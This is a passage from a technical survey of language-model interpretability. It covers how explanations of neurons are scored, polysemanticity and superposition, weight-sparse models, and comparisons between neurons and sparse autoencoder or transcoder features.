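| Model that writes the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Text collection | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

A score may legitimately change with the text collection, because some features respond only to certain kinds of text, but it shouldn't change much between random draws from the same collection. Yet the ten features that simulation or detection rated highest on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random sets would. The average over all features stayed fairly stable, so a published average can seem reliable even when the scores of single features are mostly noise.

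Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how high one can score while ignoring the description. In fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, the wrongly marked passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 in the correctly marked ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the wrongly marked passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

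Chen found a related problem in OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL. Each neuron's five top-activating passages come first in the file. Predicting 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for every other token gave an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order of the file, so it couldn't have used this method. But the comparison shows that a simulator can get a respectable correlation just by recognising which passages activate the neuron, without knowing where in the passage the neuron fires.

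Published rankings may still be right despite these shortcuts. When Chen removed the telltale marks, the accuracy of a Llama scorer barely changed, so it probably hadn't relied on them. On passages cut at random positions, where position provides no clue, Llama 3.1 8B reached a correlation of 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The description does affect the score, but we can't tell much from the size of a score until we know what the scorer would get without the description.

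The model under study also needs a control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed learned features for Pythia models with randomised weights. In many settings, descriptions of these features scored about as well as descriptions of features from the trained models. An accurate description of when a unit fires may therefore reveal nothing about what the model learned.

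### Do people agree with the scores?

Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages, on a scale from 1 to 4. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing's first place is odd, given how much its scores changed with the wording of a description in the later study. This may be because scores can agree with ratings across many descriptions even when each score is noisy. The ratings also don't show whether the neuron is inactive on other passages that fit the description equally well.

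*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fairer human test, though only for neurons in image models. Paid raters saw a description and 15 images at a time, and marked the images that contained what it described. The researchers then estimated the correlation between these labels and the neuron's activations over the full image collection.

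The raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time. At that rate, a single rater looking for a concept that appears in one image out of 1,000 would wrongly mark about 130 of the 1,000 images. The researchers therefore combined several ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was. Together with the weighted sampling described above, this cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

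One study compared five methods of writing descriptions on two image models, using both human labels and an automated score. For one model, the two rankings were the same. For the other, the same method came first in both, but another method ranked fourth by the automated score and second by the human labels. Automated scoring thus seems good enough to compare methods, at least for image models. This comparison doesn't show whether it can reliably judge the description of a single neuron.

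Few studies test more than whether an explanation predicts activations. A survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, lists ten that use simulation and three that score descriptions by intervening in the model. Feldhus and Kopf also point out that a high simulation score may partly reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns.

### What to ask of a published description

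Before relying on a description, a careful reader should look for answers to these questions:

- **What counts as firing?** The threshold affects both precision and recall. For a gated neuron, the description also has to specify the polarity.
- **How often is it wrong in each direction?** The test should use text that played no part in writing the description, cover weak activations as well as strong ones, and include near misses. A single collection isn't enough, as the BERT illusion showed.
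- **What would a wrong description score?** The simplest control is to shuffle the descriptions among neurons and score them again. A rule that never reads the description is another.
- **Does the score survive a new draw of passages?** Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting at least one measure of stability, along with the text collection, the way passages were chosen, the number of draws and the explainer model.
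- **Did anyone intervene?** If the description implies that the model uses the neuron for something, there should be an experiment that changes its activation, preferably to values that occur on ordinary text, and compares the result with the same change to other neurons.

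## Why do many neurons respond to several unrelated things?

Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, fires on "factors" in "prime factors", on "International Coven" in "International Covenant", and on many other unrelated phrases. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found such neurons while looking for ones that detect compound words. Many neurons seemed to detect a single compound almost perfectly, until the researchers ran the model on a wider range of text and found that they also fired on unrelated phrases.

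This is a typical polysemantic neuron, and its top-activating examples would be misleading. In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the top 20 examples contain German words starting with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). The ambiguity is also a problem for the model, because this neuron's activation alone doesn't give later layers enough information to distinguish which of the phrases has occurred.

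### Sharing two neurons among three concepts

The main explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in small networks. A model can use far more concepts than it has neurons, so giving each concept its own neuron would leave most of them out. The model can instead give each concept a direction, which is a pattern of activation across several neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

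In this invented example, two neurons represent three concepts. The coordinates are those that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses for three colours:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Volcanoes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three directions are 120 degrees apart, and both neurons are polysemantic. For example, neuron 2's activation is positive on tax law and negative on volcanoes, since gated neurons can take either sign.

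To find out whether a concept is present, a later layer takes the dot product of the two activations with that concept's direction and sets any negative result to zero. If several concepts are present, their activations add up:

| Concepts present | Chess reading | Tax law reading | Volcanoes reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 (was −0.5) | 0 (was −0.5) |
| Chess and tax law | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (was −1) |
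| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, all the readings are correct. When two are present, each halves the other's reading, and when all three are present, the activations cancel out. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

Interference matters less when the concepts rarely occur together. Suppose each one is present on 1 percent of tokens, independently of the others. Sharing neurons causes mistakes when two or more are present, which happens on only about 0.03 percent of tokens. If chess and tax law each had their own neuron and volcanoes had none, the model would make a mistake on every token about volcanoes, which is 1 percent of the total, or about 33 times as many. If each concept were present on half of all tokens, sharing would have no advantage, because both arrangements would cause mistakes on half of the tokens.

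Setting negative readings to zero is essential because otherwise there would be interference even when only one concept is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler case, where two concepts share one dimension. If the concepts are rare enough, a readout that sets negative values to zero can recover both almost perfectly. A purely linear readout always leaves at least half of the variation in each concept unexplained.

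Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a small network to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

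They suggest that a language model may similarly approximate a much larger network in which each concept has its own neuron, but they say it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that the nonlinear step in the toy models comes at the output, whereas each neuron in a language model has its own nonlinear step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (late 2026) still calls superposition a hypothesis.

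### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues note that a neuron can be polysemantic even if the model has enough neurons for all its concepts, just because the concepts' directions don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons represent chess as (0.7, 0.7) and tax law as (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular.

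Random starting weights are another possible cause. A neuron may by chance respond slightly to two concepts before training, and training can then strengthen both responses. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that this process produces some polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than concepts. In that case, widening the layer wouldn't eliminate them.

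*Neurons Speak in Ranges* adds that splitting text into tokens may contribute. The same word fragment can occur in unrelated words, so a neuron that detects the fragment will seem to have several meanings.

Whole words can cause similar confusion. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about both money and rivers may simply detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how similar the neuron activations were for pairs of sentences in nine models. For example, a pair could use the same word in different senses, or different words with the same meaning. They calculated the effect of the word itself from the average similarity of each type of pair:

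effect of word form = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

A positive result means that sharing a word makes the activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2, the result fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the later ones, as expected if the model gradually separates the word's senses. The result was positive in every model, including one with 70 billion parameters.

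Some of what looks like polysemanticity is therefore a response to a single word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for this in GPT-2, only 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the neurons previously counted as polysemantic lost that label. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covered only the clearest word detectors. Word forms also can't explain a neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

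### How many neurons does a concept need?

If a concept is spread over several neurons, it should be possible to detect it by combining their activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether a passage has some property, such as being in French. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which may use only k neurons:

answer "yes" if c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₖaₖ + d > 0

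The a's are the activations of the chosen neurons, and training sets the c's and d. The researchers varied k from 1 to 256 and measured accuracy with the F1 score. If accuracy is high at k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the property. They tested more than 100 properties on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same early layer that all fire on the phrase "social security". Each also fires on other text, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed.

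This works because the neurons have different additional triggers. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 3 on "social security" and up to 5 on other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their activations sum to 9 for "social security" and at most 5 for any other phrase.

Two-word phrases are well suited to superposition. There are far too many for each to have its own neuron, but only one can end at any given token, so they never interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues think that combining tokens into such phrases is one of the main functions of the early layers. As indirect evidence, neurons in the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which would help them ignore weak interference.

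In the **middle layers**, the researchers found single neurons for the language or type of a text. One neuron in Pythia-1B fires on the word "return" only in code written in the Go programming language. Another fires on French text. Such properties apply to almost every token in a passage, so interference would harm many predictions, and the model may do better by giving each property its own neuron.

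Even for these neurons, it is hard to rule out other triggers. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and a random sample of text might not include a rare second trigger.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property, but this varied greatly between properties. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some simple properties, such as capitalisation, were concentrated in fewer neurons in the smallest models. The capitalisation result fits the earlier suggestion that large models have separate neurons for different uses of capitals.

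The largest model also depended less on a single neuron than the smallest did. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest.

A probe may need several neurons to detect a concept even without superposition. For example, a probe for athletes might combine neurons for footballers, basketball players and baseball players, each with a clear meaning. Only one of these would fire for a typical athlete, whereas all three "social security" neurons fire on the same phrase. Checking whether neurons fire together can distinguish these two cases. But neurons can also fire together without superposition, since a probe for "living female footballer" could combine neurons for "living", "female" and "football".

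The Pythia models all have ungated neurons and the same training data, so the figures may differ for current models.

### One description for each meaning

One way to deal with a polysemantic neuron is to describe each of its meanings separately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduced a method that does this in three steps:

1. Collect 1,000 passages from the top 1 percent of the neuron's activation range.
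2. Convert each passage into a vector that represents its meaning, and sort the vectors into five groups of similar passages.
3. Show a language model the 20 passages with the highest activations from each group, and have it describe what they have in common.

Bills and colleagues had labelled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

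PRISM always produces five descriptions, even for a neuron with only one meaning, so it also measures how similar the descriptions are. If all five are about units of time, for example, the neuron probably has one meaning.

To test a description, the researchers compared the neuron's activations on passages written to fit the description with those on unrelated passages. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen fitting passage activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the average scores for neurons in GPT-2 XL:

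| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five | 0.85 |
| Average of PRISM's five | 0.65 |
| Single description by GPT-4 | 0.64 |
| Best of five descriptions taken from other neurons | 0.65 |
| Average of five descriptions taken from other neurons | 0.52 |

PRISM's 0.85 is the best score from five descriptions, while GPT-4's 0.64 comes from a single description, so comparing them directly would be misleading. A fairer baseline is the best of five descriptions that belong to other neurons, which scores 0.65, slightly more than GPT-4's description. PRISM's 0.85 still shows that its descriptions contain real information, but its average of 0.65 suggests that many of the additional meanings are weak or wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, PRISM's best of five scored 0.71 and its average was 0.52, compared with 0.55 for a single description made with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method.

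*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts statements about a neuron, rather than passages, into groups. GPT-4o first writes several broad descriptions and splits them into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #". A program then groups similar conditions. For each group, GPT-4o repeatedly rewrites one description, using the simulation scores of earlier versions as feedback.

The researchers tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model. They found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but two to three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting the descriptions raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of the Llama model. Both versions describe the same groups, so this comparison measures the benefit of rewriting, not whether several descriptions are better than one.

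Liu and colleagues offer only examples on that question. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has a single description about US cities such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope produced three descriptions of the same neuron: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of one idea rather than unrelated meanings. The average of five meanings per neuron may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4o words its descriptions.

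### Training models with cleaner neurons

Another approach is to train the model so that its neurons are easier to interpret in the first place. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, mention an early attempt from 2022, the softmax linear unit. It replaces the usual activation function with one that makes neurons in a layer compete:

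output = input × softmax(input)

If three neurons have inputs of 4, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05. A strong activation passes through almost unchanged while weaker ones nearly disappear, so spreading a concept over many neurons becomes less useful. The change increased the share of neurons that respond to a single concept, without making the model worse at predicting text. Gurnee and colleagues were sceptical of such attempts because they considered superposition important to model performance. They expected that trying to remove it would either just hide it or make models uncompetitive.

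In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues restricted the connections instead. They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so training is less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

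To test whether this made the models simpler, the researchers looked for the smallest part of each model that could still perform a given task when the rest was fixed at its average activation. Across 20 small coding tasks, these parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in two steps:

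1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer produce two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the closing mark is due, an attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second signal, which tells the model which mark to write.

The diagram of this circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a neuron or a single entry that a layer reads or writes. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so they can't have many other uses.

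The researchers used their understanding of another circuit to predict a mistake. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and this average determines whether it closes one or two levels of a nested list. The researchers expected a long list to lower the average, so they tested the full model on long lists and found that it closed too few brackets.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Some polysemantic neurons also remain, especially in circuits for more complex tasks.

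The small circuits also may not show how the full model works. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same kind of search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. In another circuit, a neuron layer's output distinguished questions from statements, but it didn't do so in the full model. Drori mostly set the removed parts to zero instead of their average, which may have made the problem worse. The results are a reason to distrust the search for circuits, but not necessarily the sparse models.

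### Explaining a single weight

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs to identify those places, for example by checking whether the current word is "import" or "from".

To test a program, they removed the weight everywhere except where the program applied, and then did the reverse. Each time, they calculated how much of the damage was avoided:

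recovery = 1 − (increase in error with the weight partly removed) / (increase in error with the weight fully removed)

Suppose removing the weight completely raises the error by 10 units. If we keep the weight only where the program applies, the error rises by 1, so the recovery is 0.9. If we keep it only in the other places, the error rises by 8, so the recovery is 0.2. The final score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its score was at least 0.75 and the program applied to no more than half of all tokens. The stricter "reliable" test required the average score to hold up across ten new samples of text.

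| Model | Interpretable on the original text | Reliably interpretable on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude the weights that are always zero. The most informative comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Gao and colleagues' model was trained on Python code, which may be easier to describe with simple rules about tokens. Individual weights in the ordinary models also tend to have very small effects, which makes patterns harder to measure.

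The method explains when a weight matters but not what the weight computes. It could also miss weights that depend on meaning, because the programs check only for particular tokens and their neighbours. But the method can reveal differences that a description of the whole neuron would hide. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model fires mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for single digits, and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

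## Are neurons or learned features the better unit to interpret?

Training a new model with neurons that are easier to interpret doesn't help explain a model that already exists. Since 2023, many researchers have instead left the model unchanged and trained a second network to find learned features in its activations. A layer can have many more learned features than neurons, and ideally each feature has only one meaning.

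### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They assumed that the list h of all 512 activations at a token is approximately a sum of a few directions from a much larger set:

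h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's activation, and b is a constant vector. A sparse autoencoder learns the directions, along with a rule for calculating the activations:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector and cᵢ is a constant. ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

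The second term penalises activity, so most features are zero on any given token. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

In the earlier example, chess, tax law and volcanoes shared two neurons, and a text about tax law gave the activations (−0.5, 0.87). This text can be described using two polysemantic neurons or just one feature, which has direction (−0.5, 0.87) and an activation of 1.

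A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector from that same vector. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input x:

MLP(x) ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, where fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

This is the formula for a layer of ungated neurons, with e as the input weights and v, the decoder vector, as the output weights. But a transcoder usually has far more units than the layer it approximates, and only a few are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) calls it a "sparsified" approximation of the layer. Many newer versions of both methods limit activity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k highest activations at each token, and JumpReLU keeps only those above a threshold learned for each feature.

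### The case for features

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and mainly examined one with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. One feature responds to Hebrew text and makes the model more likely to predict Hebrew characters. The most similar neuron had a correlation of only 0.1 with this feature's activation, and no neuron had Hebrew among its top-activating examples. Anyone examining the neurons one at a time would probably have missed that the model distinguishes Hebrew from other text.

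One of the researchers then rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw passages from the whole activation range, not only the top. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median score for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

Features also did better than neurons in an automated test of their effects on the model's output. Claude read a description of what activates a unit and predicted which tokens the unit promotes. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

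The features did not capture everything the layer does. With the reconstruction in place of the neurons' activations, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. An autoencoder with 131,072 features kept 94.5 percent, but it used 256 features for every neuron.

Later comparisons on larger models also favoured features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compared 100 random features of Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable and more specific. Paulo and colleagues found that features had much higher detection and fuzzing scores than neurons. Counting only the most active neurons at each token improved the neurons' scores but didn't close the gap.

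These ratings measure how easy a unit is to describe. They don't show that the model computes with that unit. Automated ratings can be high even for features of a model with random weights.

### A fairer comparison with neurons

Another way to compare units is to count how many it takes to account for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues did this with a standard benchmark on subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In harder sentences, the nearest noun is misleading. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" needs "does", although "managers" is plural.

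The researchers selected a circuit, a set of units that should be enough for the task, and set all other units to their average activations. They measured the logit difference m between the right and wrong forms of the verb and calculated two scores:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

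"With nothing" means all units are set to their averages. Suppose m is 5 in the full model and 1 with nothing. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves 1.4, its completeness is 0.1. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and, despite the name, the ideal completeness is 0. A circuit can have high faithfulness and still miss important units, because the model may have a second set of neurons that does the same job. In that case, the completeness score would be far from 0.

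Earlier studies of this kind had compared features with the entries of the MLP layer's output vector, not its neurons. This was a natural baseline for autoencoders that reconstruct the output vector, but it put neurons at a disadvantage because the circuits that were about 100 times larger were made of output entries.

Arora and colleagues also changed how they selected the units. With integrated gradients, they still needed somewhat more neurons than features. With RelP, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the features of an autoencoder trained on the MLP output. This count treats the same neuron at two tokens as two units.

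Neurons also have the advantage of reproducing the layer exactly. A feature circuit may include an error term, the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The error term can affect the model's answer, but it has no description.

However, a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. The test would give the same result even if each of the 200 neurons had several unrelated meanings. When the researchers also restricted the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

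### Many features are neurons

If neurons and features both give small circuits, some of them may be the same units. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for "neuron features", which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron.

They compared each feature's encoder weights with the sum or difference of the neuron's gate and up weights, depending on the polarity, and its decoder weights with the neuron's output weights. Both cosine similarities had to exceed 0.6, or 0.7 in the stricter tests. In most of the transcoders, the features that met this criterion formed a distinct cluster.

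Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9 percent of one transcoder's features but 63.8 percent of feature activity, because they fire much more often than other features. Across the transcoders, neuron features' share of activity at this depth ranged from 38 to 83 percent. Under the stricter threshold, their average share over the second half of each model ranged from 14 to 59 percent and exceeded half in seven of the 13 transcoders.

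Some well-known findings about features may therefore be findings about neurons. Earlier researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how far along a line of text the model is, which helps it predict line breaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B. Seven of the eight clearest each followed the activation of a single neuron.

They also found transcoder features that correspond to the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting the contributions of 87 features that write along the same directions as these neurons reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Subtracting only the 63 features that most closely match neurons reduced it to 75.2 percent. Subtracting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artifacts of training. But subtracting all 87 lowered accuracy much more than subtracting the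 63 alone, so the other 24 may still matter in combination.

### Which features match the layer's computation?

A transcoder can predict a layer's outputs well and still respond differently from the layer when its input changes. To check this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared their Jacobians. A Jacobian J is a table of how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly. For a small change d in the input:

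change in output ≈ J d

An active transcoder feature contributes the product of its decoder and encoder vectors to this table, so one can calculate the Jacobian for any group of features separately. The researchers then measured its cosine similarity to the real layer's Jacobian, treating each table as one long list. These are the results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

| Features included | Similarity to the MLP layer's Jacobian |
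|---|---|
| All active features | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All other features | about 0.05 |

The match was poor overall, and nearly all of it came from neuron features. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models tested, keeping the same number of the most active neurons, which requires no training, gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

This test suits neurons, because the layer's own Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron. It also covers only very small changes to the input, so a feature could still describe the layer's response to a larger one, such as replacing one word with another.

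Another test is whether a feature reappears when the transcoder is trained again from different random weights. If it doesn't, it may be an accident of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on the same layer, which has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if each polarity counts separately:

| Features in the transcoder | Features that reappeared | Share of these that were neuron features |
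|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of features that reappeared. Most features that weren't neuron features did not reappear, and many stayed close to their random starting directions.

The pattern was different for JumpReLU transcoders. In a transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared, but only about 13,000 of the 262,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 features were therefore stable without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which is a substantial gap because many of the published transcoders they studied, including those for Gemma 3, use JumpReLU.

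The starting weights can also change which features a transcoder learns. When the researchers started a TopK transcoder's encoder vectors near neuron directions, 92 percent of the vectors still had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron after training, compared with 11 percent from a random start. The transcoder also reached the same training error faster than it did from a random start. Different sets of features can reconstruct a layer about equally well, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the model uses those features.

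### What features can show that neurons don't

Neurons compare best with learned features when we look only at the strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten passages for one unit and ten for another, then decided which unit a new passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the top of the activation range, but accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons when the passages came from the whole range. This agrees with the ratings by Bricken and colleagues, which also covered the whole range and strongly favoured features.

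Features are also better at representing narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health". For each pair, they found the single unit in the first six layers that best distinguished it from text containing only one of the words. They then checked whether the pair appeared in the unit's top-activating example:

| Model | Transcoder features | Neurons |
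|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.7% | 0.6% |

The Qwen transcoder was trained with a special method, and one trained with an ordinary method reached only 2.6 percent, so the advantage depends heavily on the training method.

The neurons still carry information about word pairs, but it is spread over several of them. In Gemma 3 4B, probes using eight neurons were nearly as accurate as probes using eight features. This fits the earlier finding that three neurons together identify "social security" although none does so alone. Spreading information this way also helps explain why neuron features are less common in early layers, where models seem to combine tokens into phrases.

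On 113 classification tasks for broader properties, such as sentiment or the language of a text, the best single neuron was on average at least as accurate as the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested.

Features can sometimes separate the meanings of neurons in later layers too. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active:

- Neuron 5039 fires on "red" and "transparent", among other words.
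- Neuron 7405 fires on various colours and on the word "color".
- Neuron 10102 fires on words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

None of these stands for "red" alone, but a TopK transcoder had features whose top-activating examples contained only that word. The decoder vector of one of them was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output weights:

v ≈ 0.68 w₅₀₃₉ + 0.38 w₇₄₀₅ + 0.15 w₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09 w₄₁₃₇

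This sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The feature seems to combine the "red" neuron with the colour neuron, which excludes "transparent". However, a published transcoder for the same layer had only neuron features in this circuit, and one of them responded to both "red" and "transparent".

The choice also depends on what the replacement units have to reproduce. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token, usually between 32 and 128. Without correction, these neurons reproduced both the layer's output and the model's predictions less accurately than a transcoder did. With a trained linear correction, they matched the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, but still reproduced the layer's output less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct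 doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison may favour neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match the original model's predictions.

### A model whose units are known

In most models, nobody knows the true units, so researchers can't check directly whether a method finds them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small five-layer model to get around this problem and trained it on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations can contribute at each token.

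These neurons are unusually easy to interpret. GPT-4o mini described 100 of them, then used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. Its accuracy averaged 86.6 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for neurons from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50 percent.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features, of which eight were active at a time. For every neuron, they found the learned feature whose output direction was most similar to the neuron's output weights. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder.

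The autoencoder did worse even though a perfect solution existed, with one feature for each neuron. It reconstructed the layer's output with an error of only 3.8 percent, so its features could be useful for reconstruction without being the units the model uses. The transcoder, whose error was 1 percent, has to reproduce how the output depends on the input, which Korznikov and colleagues think makes such misleading solutions less likely.

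This result supports transcoders over autoencoders. But it can't show whether neurons are the right units in ordinary models, because Korznikov and colleagues designed their model so that its neurons would be the right units.

They also trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192, to see what happens when a layer has fewer neurons. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, and each of the smaller layer's neurons mixed about 150 sparse neurons. One neuron in the smaller layer responded to unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and time expressions after "upon". The superposition hypothesis predicts this mixing, but the smaller layer learned only to imitate the sparse layer's outputs, not to predict text.

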